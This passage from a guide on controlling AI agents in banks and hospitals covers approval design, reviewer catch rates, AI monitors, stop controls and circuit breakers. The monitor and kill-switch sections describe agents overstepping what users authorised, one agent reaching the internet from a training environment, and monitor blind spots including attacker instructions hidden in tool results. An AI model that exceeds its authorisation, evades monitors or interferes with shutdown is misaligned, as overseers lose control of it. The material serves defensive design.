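| 20–30 | Opens the complaint and both fee entries as they were on 12 November | Only the current versions exist, or a fingerprint doesn't match |
| 30–40 | Replays the decision with version 31 of the policy | The old rules are missing, or the engine returns a different decision |
| 40–50 | Confirms who approved the refund and what was on the screen | A name with no signature, or no copy of the screen's content |
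| 50–60 | Recalculates the chain up to the external auditor's fingerprint | The fingerprints differ, or the only copy is in the same store |

She then writes a one-page account of the decision. The organiser compares it with the customer's file and asks Priya Nair whether it matches what she remembers doing.

The bank should repeat the drill with a refused request, a case that passed through several agents, and a record close to its deletion date. In one round, the organiser should secretly alter an amount in a copy of the audit trail and recalculate the later fingerprints, to see whether the auditor notices. If the auditor has to call an engineer, the organiser should write down her question, because the record should contain the answer.

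## Designing human approval that catches errors

The audit trail can prove that Priya Nair accepted the $300 refund at 10:58:31, but she might also have accepted it if the two fees had been for different services and the refund had been a mistake. Her approval protects the bank only if she would have caught that mistake, which depends on what her screen shows, how many other cases are waiting and whether refusing gets her into trouble.

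### What an approval point has to specify

The FSB's risk-based triggers and the cost threshold worked out earlier help the bank decide which actions to send to a person. The bank must then decide what happens after a trigger fires. Here is a specification for the refund agent, filled in for the $300 case.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A refund above $200 and up to $500, or any refund with missing or conflicting ledger evidence |
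| Who may decide | A card-services supervisor who knows fee disputes and had no part in starting the task |
| Proposed action | Refund $300 to the account ending 4471 |
| Source evidence | The complaint and both fee entries, loaded from the ledger, with any differences between the entries highlighted |
| Reason for escalation | The amount exceeds the agent's $200 limit |
| Consequences | If she accepts, the money leaves at once and the agent writes to the customer. If she rejects, the customer receives a refusal and can challenge it |
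| Time allowed | Two working hours, with the case going to a deputy after one |
| If nobody answers | The bank doesn't pay, the complaints team takes over the case, and the customer hears about the delay |
| Second approver | Required if the receiving account's details changed in the past 30 days |

The evidence should come from the ledger, because an agent that has misread the entries will also summarise them wrongly. It should also be easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. If Nair has to open three systems to compare two service codes, she will probably trust the agent without checking.

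The agent's argument for the refund can stay hidden until the reviewer clicks a button, because explanations seem to help reviewers less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another study it describes, explanations made physicians agree more often with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

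The reason for escalation should be specific enough that Nair knows what to check, such as "the two fees have different service codes" rather than "medium risk."

Reviewers also need to know enough to disagree with the agent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with about 20 radiology residents, found that more training strongly protected them against wrong AI advice. The researchers want to see this repeated with a larger group.

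If nobody responds to a request to approve a payment, the control plane should refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar default when a program runs it with nobody present. It denies any call that needs approval unless someone has permitted that call in advance. An insurer can't do the same for decisions about care. If the control plane treated a clinician's silence as a refusal, a patient in California could be denied a scan because a timer ran out, without any clinician having made the decision. When a clinician doesn't respond, the case has to go to another clinician.

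Two approvers make sense for actions that could do serious and permanent harm or let a dishonest employee profit. If two reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors independently, together they miss 9 percent instead of 30. But a reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved the action is no longer independent, so each should decide without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, the action should wait for someone more senior to decide.

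### Staffing the queue

Suppose the bank's agents take 2,000 actions a day and escalate 8 percent of them. Reviewing those 160 cases at six minutes each takes 16 hours. Three reviewers with six productive hours each can do this with two hours to spare.

If the bank tightened its rules until agents escalated 40 percent of actions, the same three people would face 800 cases and have 81 seconds for each. They would stop opening the ledger without being told to. To keep six minutes for each case, the bank would need 80 hours of review a day, or fourteen people.

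A daily total also hides busy periods and absences. Suppose half of the 160 cases arrive evenly over two hours in the morning. Three people can finish 60 in that time, so 20 are left waiting, and the last customer waits 40 minutes before a reviewer starts on her case. If one of the three is off sick, the other two have four and a half minutes per case.

Without a limit on their pace, reviewers under this pressure will speed up, and managers won't be able to tell from the queue that they are checking less. The bank can have the control plane give each reviewer no more than ten cases an hour. The queue will then grow and customers will wait, but managers can see the backlog and respond by adding staff or changing the triggers.

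### How often reviewers catch a wrong action

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in which they approved or refused an agent's proposed commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

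The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automatic check. A supervisor responsible for a bank's money might well do better, but a bank that assumes a 70 percent catch rate should want evidence for it.

Approval rates from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93 percent. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so users are right to approve them. If 1 percent of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Override rates for drug-safety alerts in hospitals are ambiguous for the same reason. A doctor who dismisses nearly every alert may have stopped reading them, or the software may keep warning her about combinations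 she has good reason to prescribe.

Medical experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known answers. The clearest is an older one by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

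| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. But the researchers made up the suggestions, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so the experiment can't show how often a real product would mislead a radiologist. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, had similar results. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice left them less accurate than they were without any.

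Other trials found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial, in which the same pathologists worked both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's mistake. That is 0.2 percent of all observations but 10 percent of those in which the AI was wrong, so the low overall rate is due in large part to the model's accuracy.

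In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and the notes of doctors who hadn't. This makes it unlikely that the doctors copied the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The effect of time pressure is also unsettled, according to the review of earlier work in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). A bank therefore has to measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch, rather than rely on figures for radiologists or programmers.

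### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

PxDx, a process used by the American health insurer Cigna, is a well-known example of an approval point with almost every setting wrong. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on the process, which Cigna had used for more than a decade. Software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the claimed test necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

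Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes per claim. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Each month, Cigna sent the doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. It expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so a doctor would rarely learn that a denial had been wrong. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

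Cigna called the reporting "riddled with factual errors". It said that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the review took place after treatment, and that 94 percent of the claims were paid automatically. It also denied that the process involved algorithms or AI. The trade publication Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that mismatched claims went to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. The complaint was about the claims Cigna denied, so the 94 percent figure doesn't address it. The limit of 50 is consistent with the former doctor's account.

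Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their policies required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the policy. The judge added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

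That ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so the judge took the patients' allegations as true. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, and he dismissed three patients from the rest of the case because the evidence showed that PxDx hadn't handled their claims. In its formal answer in May 2025, Cigna denied any violation and again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, lists two remaining plaintiffs, a trial date of 30 November 2027 and a parallel class action in Connecticut.

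The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, applies similar reasoning to recruitment. If software gives a candidate a low score and a hiring manager rejects the candidate with a click, the click may not count as meaningful human involvement.

### What might raise the catch rate

#### Fewer and better-aimed escalations

Suppose 20 of the bank's 2,000 daily actions are wrong. If the control plane picked 160 actions at random for review, the reviewers together would see one or two errors a day. If well-chosen triggers picked 160 actions that included 12 of the 20 errors, about one case in thirteen would be wrong, and each reviewer would have about four errors a day to find.

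Anthropic's figures suggest that people look harder at larger and less frequent decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of requests to run a single command, but 39 percent of the plans the agent submits before it starts work. Some of this difference must have another cause, since people can reject a safe plan because they dislike it. Still, a bank could have a supervisor approve the handling of a whole complaint instead of each of its five steps.

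A warning on the right cases can also direct a reviewer's attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. To help them judge which recommendations to doubt, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure, and errors are much rarer in practice than the one in two used in the trial.

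#### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Nair could look at the complaint and the ledger, record whether she would pay, and only then see what the agent proposes. The evidence that this order works better is mixed. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI both as a first opinion and as a second opinion, after the doctor's own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so AI helped even when its opinion came first.

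A recorded first judgement is more clearly useful for measurement. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a way to count cases in which a person had the right answer but changed it to match the machine's wrong one. If Nair first wrote "separate services, don't pay" and then accepted the refund, the bank would know that the agent's proposal had swayed her. Without the first answer, it couldn't distinguish this from a case she never understood. Since recording takes extra time, the bank could require it for a random tenth of cases and for every case that needs two approvers.

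#### Planted errors

The bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate much as Anthropic's study did. The bank takes a past refund, changes one fact, such as the service code on a fee, and puts the case in the queue. The enforcement point blocks the payment whatever the reviewer decides, and the audit trail marks the case as a test. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests.

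With three planted errors a day, the bank has 60 results after twenty working days. If reviewers catch 42, the estimated catch rate is 70 percent, and the true rate probably lies between about 57 and 80 percent. That is precise enough to judge the approval point but not to judge Nair, who would have seen about 20 of the 60. If she caught 14, her true rate could be anywhere from 48 to 86 percent.

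This result changes the earlier calculation of when a review is worth its cost. If the bank's supervisors caught 13.6 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and the agent got 0.5 percent of refunds wrong, a $6 review would pay only where a mistake cost more than about $8,800, up from $1,714 at a catch rate of 70 percent.

Planted errors need to resemble the agent's real ones. A $300 refund for a $3 fee would be so easy to spot that it would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. It is better to use mistakes that staff have found in checked samples of the agent's work. The tests also take up reviewers' time, 18 minutes a day in this example, so a hospital shouldn't add them to an urgent queue that is already full.

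#### Rotation

The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study is a reason to limit how long anyone reviews without a break, but the evidence is indirect because the study didn't test breaks or a change of task. Each of the three reviewers in the staffing example handles about 53 cases a day, but each review takes six minutes, while a programmer answers a prompt in seconds. The bank could compare how many planted errors its reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift before it changes the rota. Moving people between queues too often has a drawback, since a supervisor who has seen hundreds of fee disputes can recognize an unusual one.

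#### Authority to refuse

In guidance from 2019, the ICO said that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against an automated recommendation. A job description that grants this authority isn't enough if everything else discourages reviewers from using it. If Nair can accept a refund with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, and her manager ranks supervisors by cases cleared, she will learn to accept refunds.

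The bank should make approving and refusing a payment equally easy, and stop ranking reviewers by speed. A manager who overturns a refusal should have to sign for the payment himself. The case for these rules rests on common sense and on examples such as Cigna's, where the scorecards rewarded the opposite. To keep reviewers from protecting themselves by refusing everything, the bank can have a second person check some refusals.

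### Whether an AI monitor should review first

Some people want a person to approve every action with serious consequences. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, reports that speakers at a Bloomberg event in October stressed keeping a human in the loop. In a few trial interviews for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, all the physicians agreed that AI shouldn't replace them as decision-makers. A person can answer to a court or a patient for a decision, and in some areas the law requires a person to be involved.

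The opposing view is that people can't keep up, so much of this approval is a formality. Markus Nispel, an executive at the network supplier Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval becomes a ritual as alerts multiply, and that people should judge outcomes instead. For a payment that nobody can recover, that is too late. The more serious alternative is an AI monitor, which could check such a payment beforehand.

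#### How one monitor works

In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, clearly safe actions, such as reading a file, skip the monitor. A fast check either allows each remaining action or flags it as suspicious, and a slower check reasons about the flagged ones. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the program ends if the agent is running unattended.

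In Anthropic's engineering tests, the monitor blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, all by mistake. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In the study with 1,053 testers, the monitor blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6 percent for the testers.

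Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

#### Shared blind spots

The main objection is that a monitor may miss the same errors that the agent makes. If both run on the same model, and that model treats any two fees of $300 as duplicates, the agent will propose the refund and the monitor will pass it. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* lists correlated errors and models' tendency to favour their own output among the risks of having one AI system assess another. A monitor may also accept false information too readily. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical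 Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, found that whether AI agents deferred to false findings depended on their supposed source.

One option is to use a monitor from a different model family, or several, as Qazi and colleagues did for their traffic light. This should help, though models trained on largely the same text can still make the same mistakes.

Another option is to give the monitor different information. Anthropic withholds the agent's own comments from its monitor so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they may carry an attacker's instructions. When its engineers added both back, the monitor did worse on overreaching actions. A bank would have to adapt this design because its monitor couldn't compare the two fee entries without tool results. The monitor should instead fetch the entries directly from the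 ledger.

People also miss dangerous commands, and a rough check of Anthropic's figures suggests that they tend to miss the same ones as the monitor. The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor let through, or about 5 percent. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the monitor's. Adding their refusals to the monitor's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Hurried human approval is therefore a poor backup for a monitor, even if one accepts the objection about shared blind spots.

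#### Dividing the work

To see how staffing affects the dispute, suppose the bank's rules flag 800 cases a day, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 70 percent of errors with six minutes per case and 20 percent with 81 seconds.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Wrong cases they see | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review all 800 quickly | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| People review all 800 carefully | 14 | 20 | 14 |
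| A good monitor picks 160 for careful review | 3 | 18 | About 13 |
| A monitor that shares many of the agent's blind spots picks 160 | 3 | 8 | About 6 |

Fourteen careful reviewers do best, and a bank that can afford them could reasonably do without the monitor. With three reviewers, the monitor is worth having if it sends them at least 6 of the 20 wrong cases. The bank should check this by mixing a random share of the cases the monitor would have cleared into the reviewers' queue, so they can't tell them apart from the others. A later section uses the same kind of sampling for closed money-laundering alerts.

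Where the law requires a person to decide, the monitor can only rank the cases. A California insurer could use one to send the most doubtful denials to its most experienced clinicians. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The monitor's known mistakes also suggest which cases people should still review. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hadn't agreed to overwrite its history. At the bank, a customer who writes "please sort out my account" hasn't asked anyone to close it. When a serious action depends on what someone meant to authorise, the control plane should send it to a person who can call them and ask.

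## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Reviewers and monitors will miss some errors, so firms also need a way to stop an agent that is making them. Many don't seem to have one. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), an article by the market research firm's head of content marketing, reports that 35 percent of security leaders can't shut down a rogue agent. The article doesn't describe the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide.

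### Five stop controls

A good stop control halts the whole fault and as little else as possible. The bank could set up five, from narrow to wide.

| Control | What stops | Who may use it | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | One customer's case | Any supervisor handling the case | The control plane saves the case at its last completed step |
| Block one tool | Refunds by any agent | Payments operator on duty | Agents keep reading complaints, and refunds wait for a person |
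| Revoke one agent's credentials | Everything card-refunds-01 does | Its owner, the operator on duty or the security team | Open cases go to card-services staff |
| Halt every agent of a type | For example, all agents using release 4.1 of the supplier's model | Incident manager on duty | Open cases go to staff in each department |
| Halt all agents | Every agent in the bank, except those on a short list agreed beforehand | Incident manager on duty, who tells executives afterwards | Every department switches to manual work |

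One person should be able to order even the widest stop, because a committee takes too long to assemble. Restarting can be slower, so the bank could require approval from two people, including one from outside the team that runs the agent.

Revoking credentials may not stop an agent immediately. The refund agent's credential lasts an hour, so if the bank only stops renewing it, the agent could keep paying refunds until the credential expires. The enforcement point should therefore check every call against a list of stopped agents. The stop also has to cover any work the agent has delegated or scheduled for later.

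Stopping an agent can leave a case half finished. Suppose a bank halts an agent just after it pays a refund and before it closes the complaint. A clerk who picks up the open complaint might pay the customer again. The control plane should show staff each unfinished case and its last confirmed step, and staff should check the payment ledger before doing anything else.

### How many payments get through

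The number of actions a faulty agent takes before it stops is its rate multiplied by the time the firm needs to detect the fault, decide what to do and stop the agent. Suppose a fault causes the refund agent to loop, making 30 payments a minute of $150 each. If the bank takes ten minutes to detect this, five to decide and one to stop the agent, the agent makes 30 × 16 = 480 payments, worth $72,000.

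| Change | Detect | Decide | Take effect | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min | 5 min | 1 min | 480 |
| Instant effect | 10 min | 5 min | 0 min | 450 |
| Operator may stop the agent without asking | 10 min | 1 min | 1 min | 360 |
| Automatic alert | 2 min | 5 min | 1 min | 240 |
| Automatic alert, and operator may stop the agent without asking | 2 min | 1 min | 1 min | 120 |

The decision time is the cheapest to shorten, because it takes little more than a written rule letting the operator on duty stop the agent without phoning its owner. This prevents 120 payments. Faster detection prevents more, but the bank has to pay for constant monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring the company's research models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

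After a highest-priority alert, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes would be far too long for the bank, since the looping agent would make 900 payments in that time. One minute would be reasonable, because pausing for a false alarm would only delay some refunds.

### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that stops an agent when a measurement passes a set value, without anyone having to notice the fault or decide what to do. If the rule runs at the enforcement point, the agent's next call fails.

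At 2,000 refunds in a 40-hour week, the refund agent normally pays about eight every ten minutes. A breaker that allows at most 30 in any ten minutes would stop the loop after 30 payments of $150, or $4,500. The $30,000 daily cap suggested earlier would also stop it, but only after 200 payments, assuming the agent had paid nothing else that day.

A rate limit can't detect an agent that pays the wrong refunds at its usual speed. To catch some of these faults, the bank could also stop the agent if it pays more refunds than it has received complaints, or if supervisors suddenly reject many more of its proposals. A plausible refund for a fee the customer owed would trip none of these circuit breakers, so the bank still needs to review a sample of refunds.

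Breakers also trip when the agent is working properly. If the bank charges 10,000 customers a wrong fee overnight, the agent will rightly pay many refunds the next morning, and the breaker will stop it just when customers need it. An attacker could cause the same stoppage by filing hundreds of complaints. One remedy is to set two thresholds, with the first sending refunds to a supervisor and the second stopping the agent.

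### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it couldn't stop its software quickly enough. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the flag that had once switched the old code on. The old code had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere without retesting the code, so the eighth server kept sending orders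 indefinitely.

The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

The SEC found that several controls were missing or useless:

- Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.
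- The main risk-monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- Staff had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Without that guidance, Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had controls that automatically shut down some strategies when losses passed a limit. The firm settled for a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive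 trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

When an AI agent malfunctions, staff should stop it first and diagnose the fault afterwards. The payment process itself should enforce limits, because a limit on a dashboard depends on someone noticing a breach. Engineers should remove tools that agents no longer use and test an earlier version of an agent before going back to it.

Knight's fault produced millions of trades and was visible within minutes, even though staff didn't understand it. But an agent that misjudges refunds can keep making the same mistake for weeks while working at a normal pace. Knight is therefore better evidence that circuit breakers can stop loops than that they can stop bad judgment.

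### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes Control Room, a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's post *Control Room*, the system tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing.

The Chinese news site Ifeng explains how Control Room stops a job in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions for reuse, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. Control Room fails closed during an outage or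 when someone tampers with it.

Control Room covers OpenAI's own research jobs. OpenAI's customer services run on a separate architecture with their own shutdown arrangements, so a bank that uses an OpenAI model shouldn't rely on Control Room to stop its refund agent. The bank can copy the design at its own enforcement point. If the agent makes 30 payments a minute, a 35-second delay in stopping it would let about 17 more payments through.

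A fast halt also doesn't shorten the time it takes to detect a problem or decide to stop the agent. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its agents reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). An agent making 30 payments a minute would make 4,500 in that time.

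### What the firm can undo

After stopping an agent, the firm has to deal with what the agent has already done. It can *reverse* some actions, which restores the earlier state. For others it can only *compensate*, which means taking a new action to offset the first, such as sending a correction after a wrong letter. Some effects are permanent. An action that can be reversed at first may later allow only compensation, and then become permanent.

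| Action | Reversible until | Compensation after that | What may be permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a wrong refund | The bank releases the money | Ask the customer to return it | The loss, if she can't repay |
| Send a replacement card to a wrong address | The card is in the post | Cancel it and send another | A stranger's knowledge of the customer's details |
| Email test results to the wrong person | The email leaves the hospital | Ask the recipient to delete it and inform the patient | The disclosure |
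| Prescribe the wrong medicine | The pharmacy dispenses it | Reach the patient before she takes it | The effects of any dose she has taken |

A delay before an action becomes final can therefore be more useful than a faster stop. The looping agent made its 480 payments in 16 minutes. If the bank held every refund for an hour, it could cancel all 480 before any money left. A delay is less suitable for a medicine that a patient needs immediately.

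The clean-up can cause new errors. Suppose the agent had been misreading fee entries instead of looping, and only 144 of the 480 refunds were wrong. Reversing them all would take money from 336 customers who were owed it. Checking all 480 at six minutes each would take 48 hours of work, and staff could do it only if the audit trail showed which entries the agent had used.

Staff should start with actions that are about to become permanent, such as a card waiting for the afternoon post. They should test any bulk correction on a few cases first and not use the faulty agent to make the correction.

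### Returning the work to people

A stop control is hard to use if nobody can take over the agent's work. The refund agent pays about 400 refunds a day. If a person needs 12 minutes to handle each one, replacing the agent would take 80 hours of work a day, which would require fourteen people with six productive hours each. A team of three could handle 90 refunds a day, leaving 310 customers waiting after the first day and 930 after the third.

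The bank could train staff from other departments to help, or ask a contractor to keep people available. It should also decide which customers to help first, such as those whose accounts are overdrawn because of the disputed fee. If the fault is only in the payment step, the agent could still gather the ledger entries while people make the payments, which would save much of the 12 minutes.

These people need practice. A supervisor who has spent two years only approving an agent's proposals may no longer know how to search the ledger, so the bank could have staff handle a few complaints each month without the agent. The bank should also limit the agent's speed after restarting it, since clearing a backlog of 930 at full speed would trip the new circuit breaker.

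Switching to another supplier's model may restore service sooner than finding fourteen people. But the replacement should start with a lower autonomy limit, as it should after any change of model.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

A firm may also lose its agents if the government orders a supplier to stop a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security this power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of late November 2026, so nobody has to comply with it yet.

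The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It would apply to a company that operated such a system or a product containing one, offered the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Most banks and hospitals would presumably fall below that revenue threshold, but their largest model suppliers might not.

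Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, which could include slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version.

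The department could order a company to act once it determined that a covered incident had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The bill's text defines these incidents, some of them broadly, although IDC describes its standard as undefined. Incidents during structured testing don't count. That exclusion matters because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach that preceded the bill began inside a test.

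An appeal would not suspend an order. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

The bill's clause on notice may be the most important one for a bank. A supplier under an order would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", but the bill doesn't guarantee them any warning beforehand. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) also raises business continuity. A bank that had planned for a failed model could use the same plan if its supplier came under an order.

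The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses and Lieu will be part of the House leadership. But Giella reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) that President Trump said before the midterms he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. She adds that AI is one of the few areas with support from both parties.

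### A stop drill

A firm can measure how long it takes to stop an agent by staging a fault in a copy of the live system. For example, the organiser of the drill could make a test agent pay 30 refunds a minute to test accounts. The staff on duty know that a drill will happen that month but not when. They have to notice the fault, stop the agent, list the unfinished cases and start handling complaints by hand.

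| Figure to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first wrong payment until a person reads an alert |
| Time to decide | From then until someone gives the stop order |
| Time to take effect | From the order to the last payment in the ledger |
| Exposure | Number and value of the wrong payments |
| Unfinished cases | Share that the control plane lists with the correct last step |
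| Recovery | Payments reversed, compensated for and lost |
| Manual work | Time until a person completes the first case, and cases completed per hour |
| Restart | Time from the repair to normal service, and who approved it |

The bank should run the drill once with the circuit breakers on and once with them off, because a working breaker will hide a slow human response. It should also test each of the five stop controls and hold at least one drill at night, when the person who knows the system best is at home.

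Before the bank's staff go home after the drill, someone should confirm that the test accounts are closed, the live agents are using live data and every circuit breaker is back on. Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend in October 2011, ten months before its major loss. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC.

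## Worked example in finance: an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts

A bank has to look for errors made by an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts. When the agent wrongly closes an alert, the bank loses no money and the customer has no reason to complain, so the mistake can stay hidden for years. A refund agent stuck in a loop, by contrast, leaves payments in a ledger that somebody can count.

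### How alert review works

Banks must watch their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the authorities. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* describes the usual process. Monitoring software checks completed transactions and raises alerts. A simple rule might flag any cash deposit above €10,000, while a machine-learning model might score a customer's behaviour on many measures at once. An analyst closes the alert if the activity has a plausible explanation and otherwise escalates it for investigation. If the investigators can't reasonably exclude money laundering, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which may pass it to the police.

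Rules produce many false alarms because restaurants, like drug dealers, deposit a lot of cash. Checking them is expensive. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that Dutch banks spend €1.4 billion a year on this work, while the authorities seized about €400 million in criminal assets in 2024.

Some banks already let software close alerts. They train a model on old alerts with known outcomes, and the model closes any new alert whose estimated chance of leading to a report falls below a threshold. An AI agent can also read payment descriptions, look up who received the money and write an explanation.

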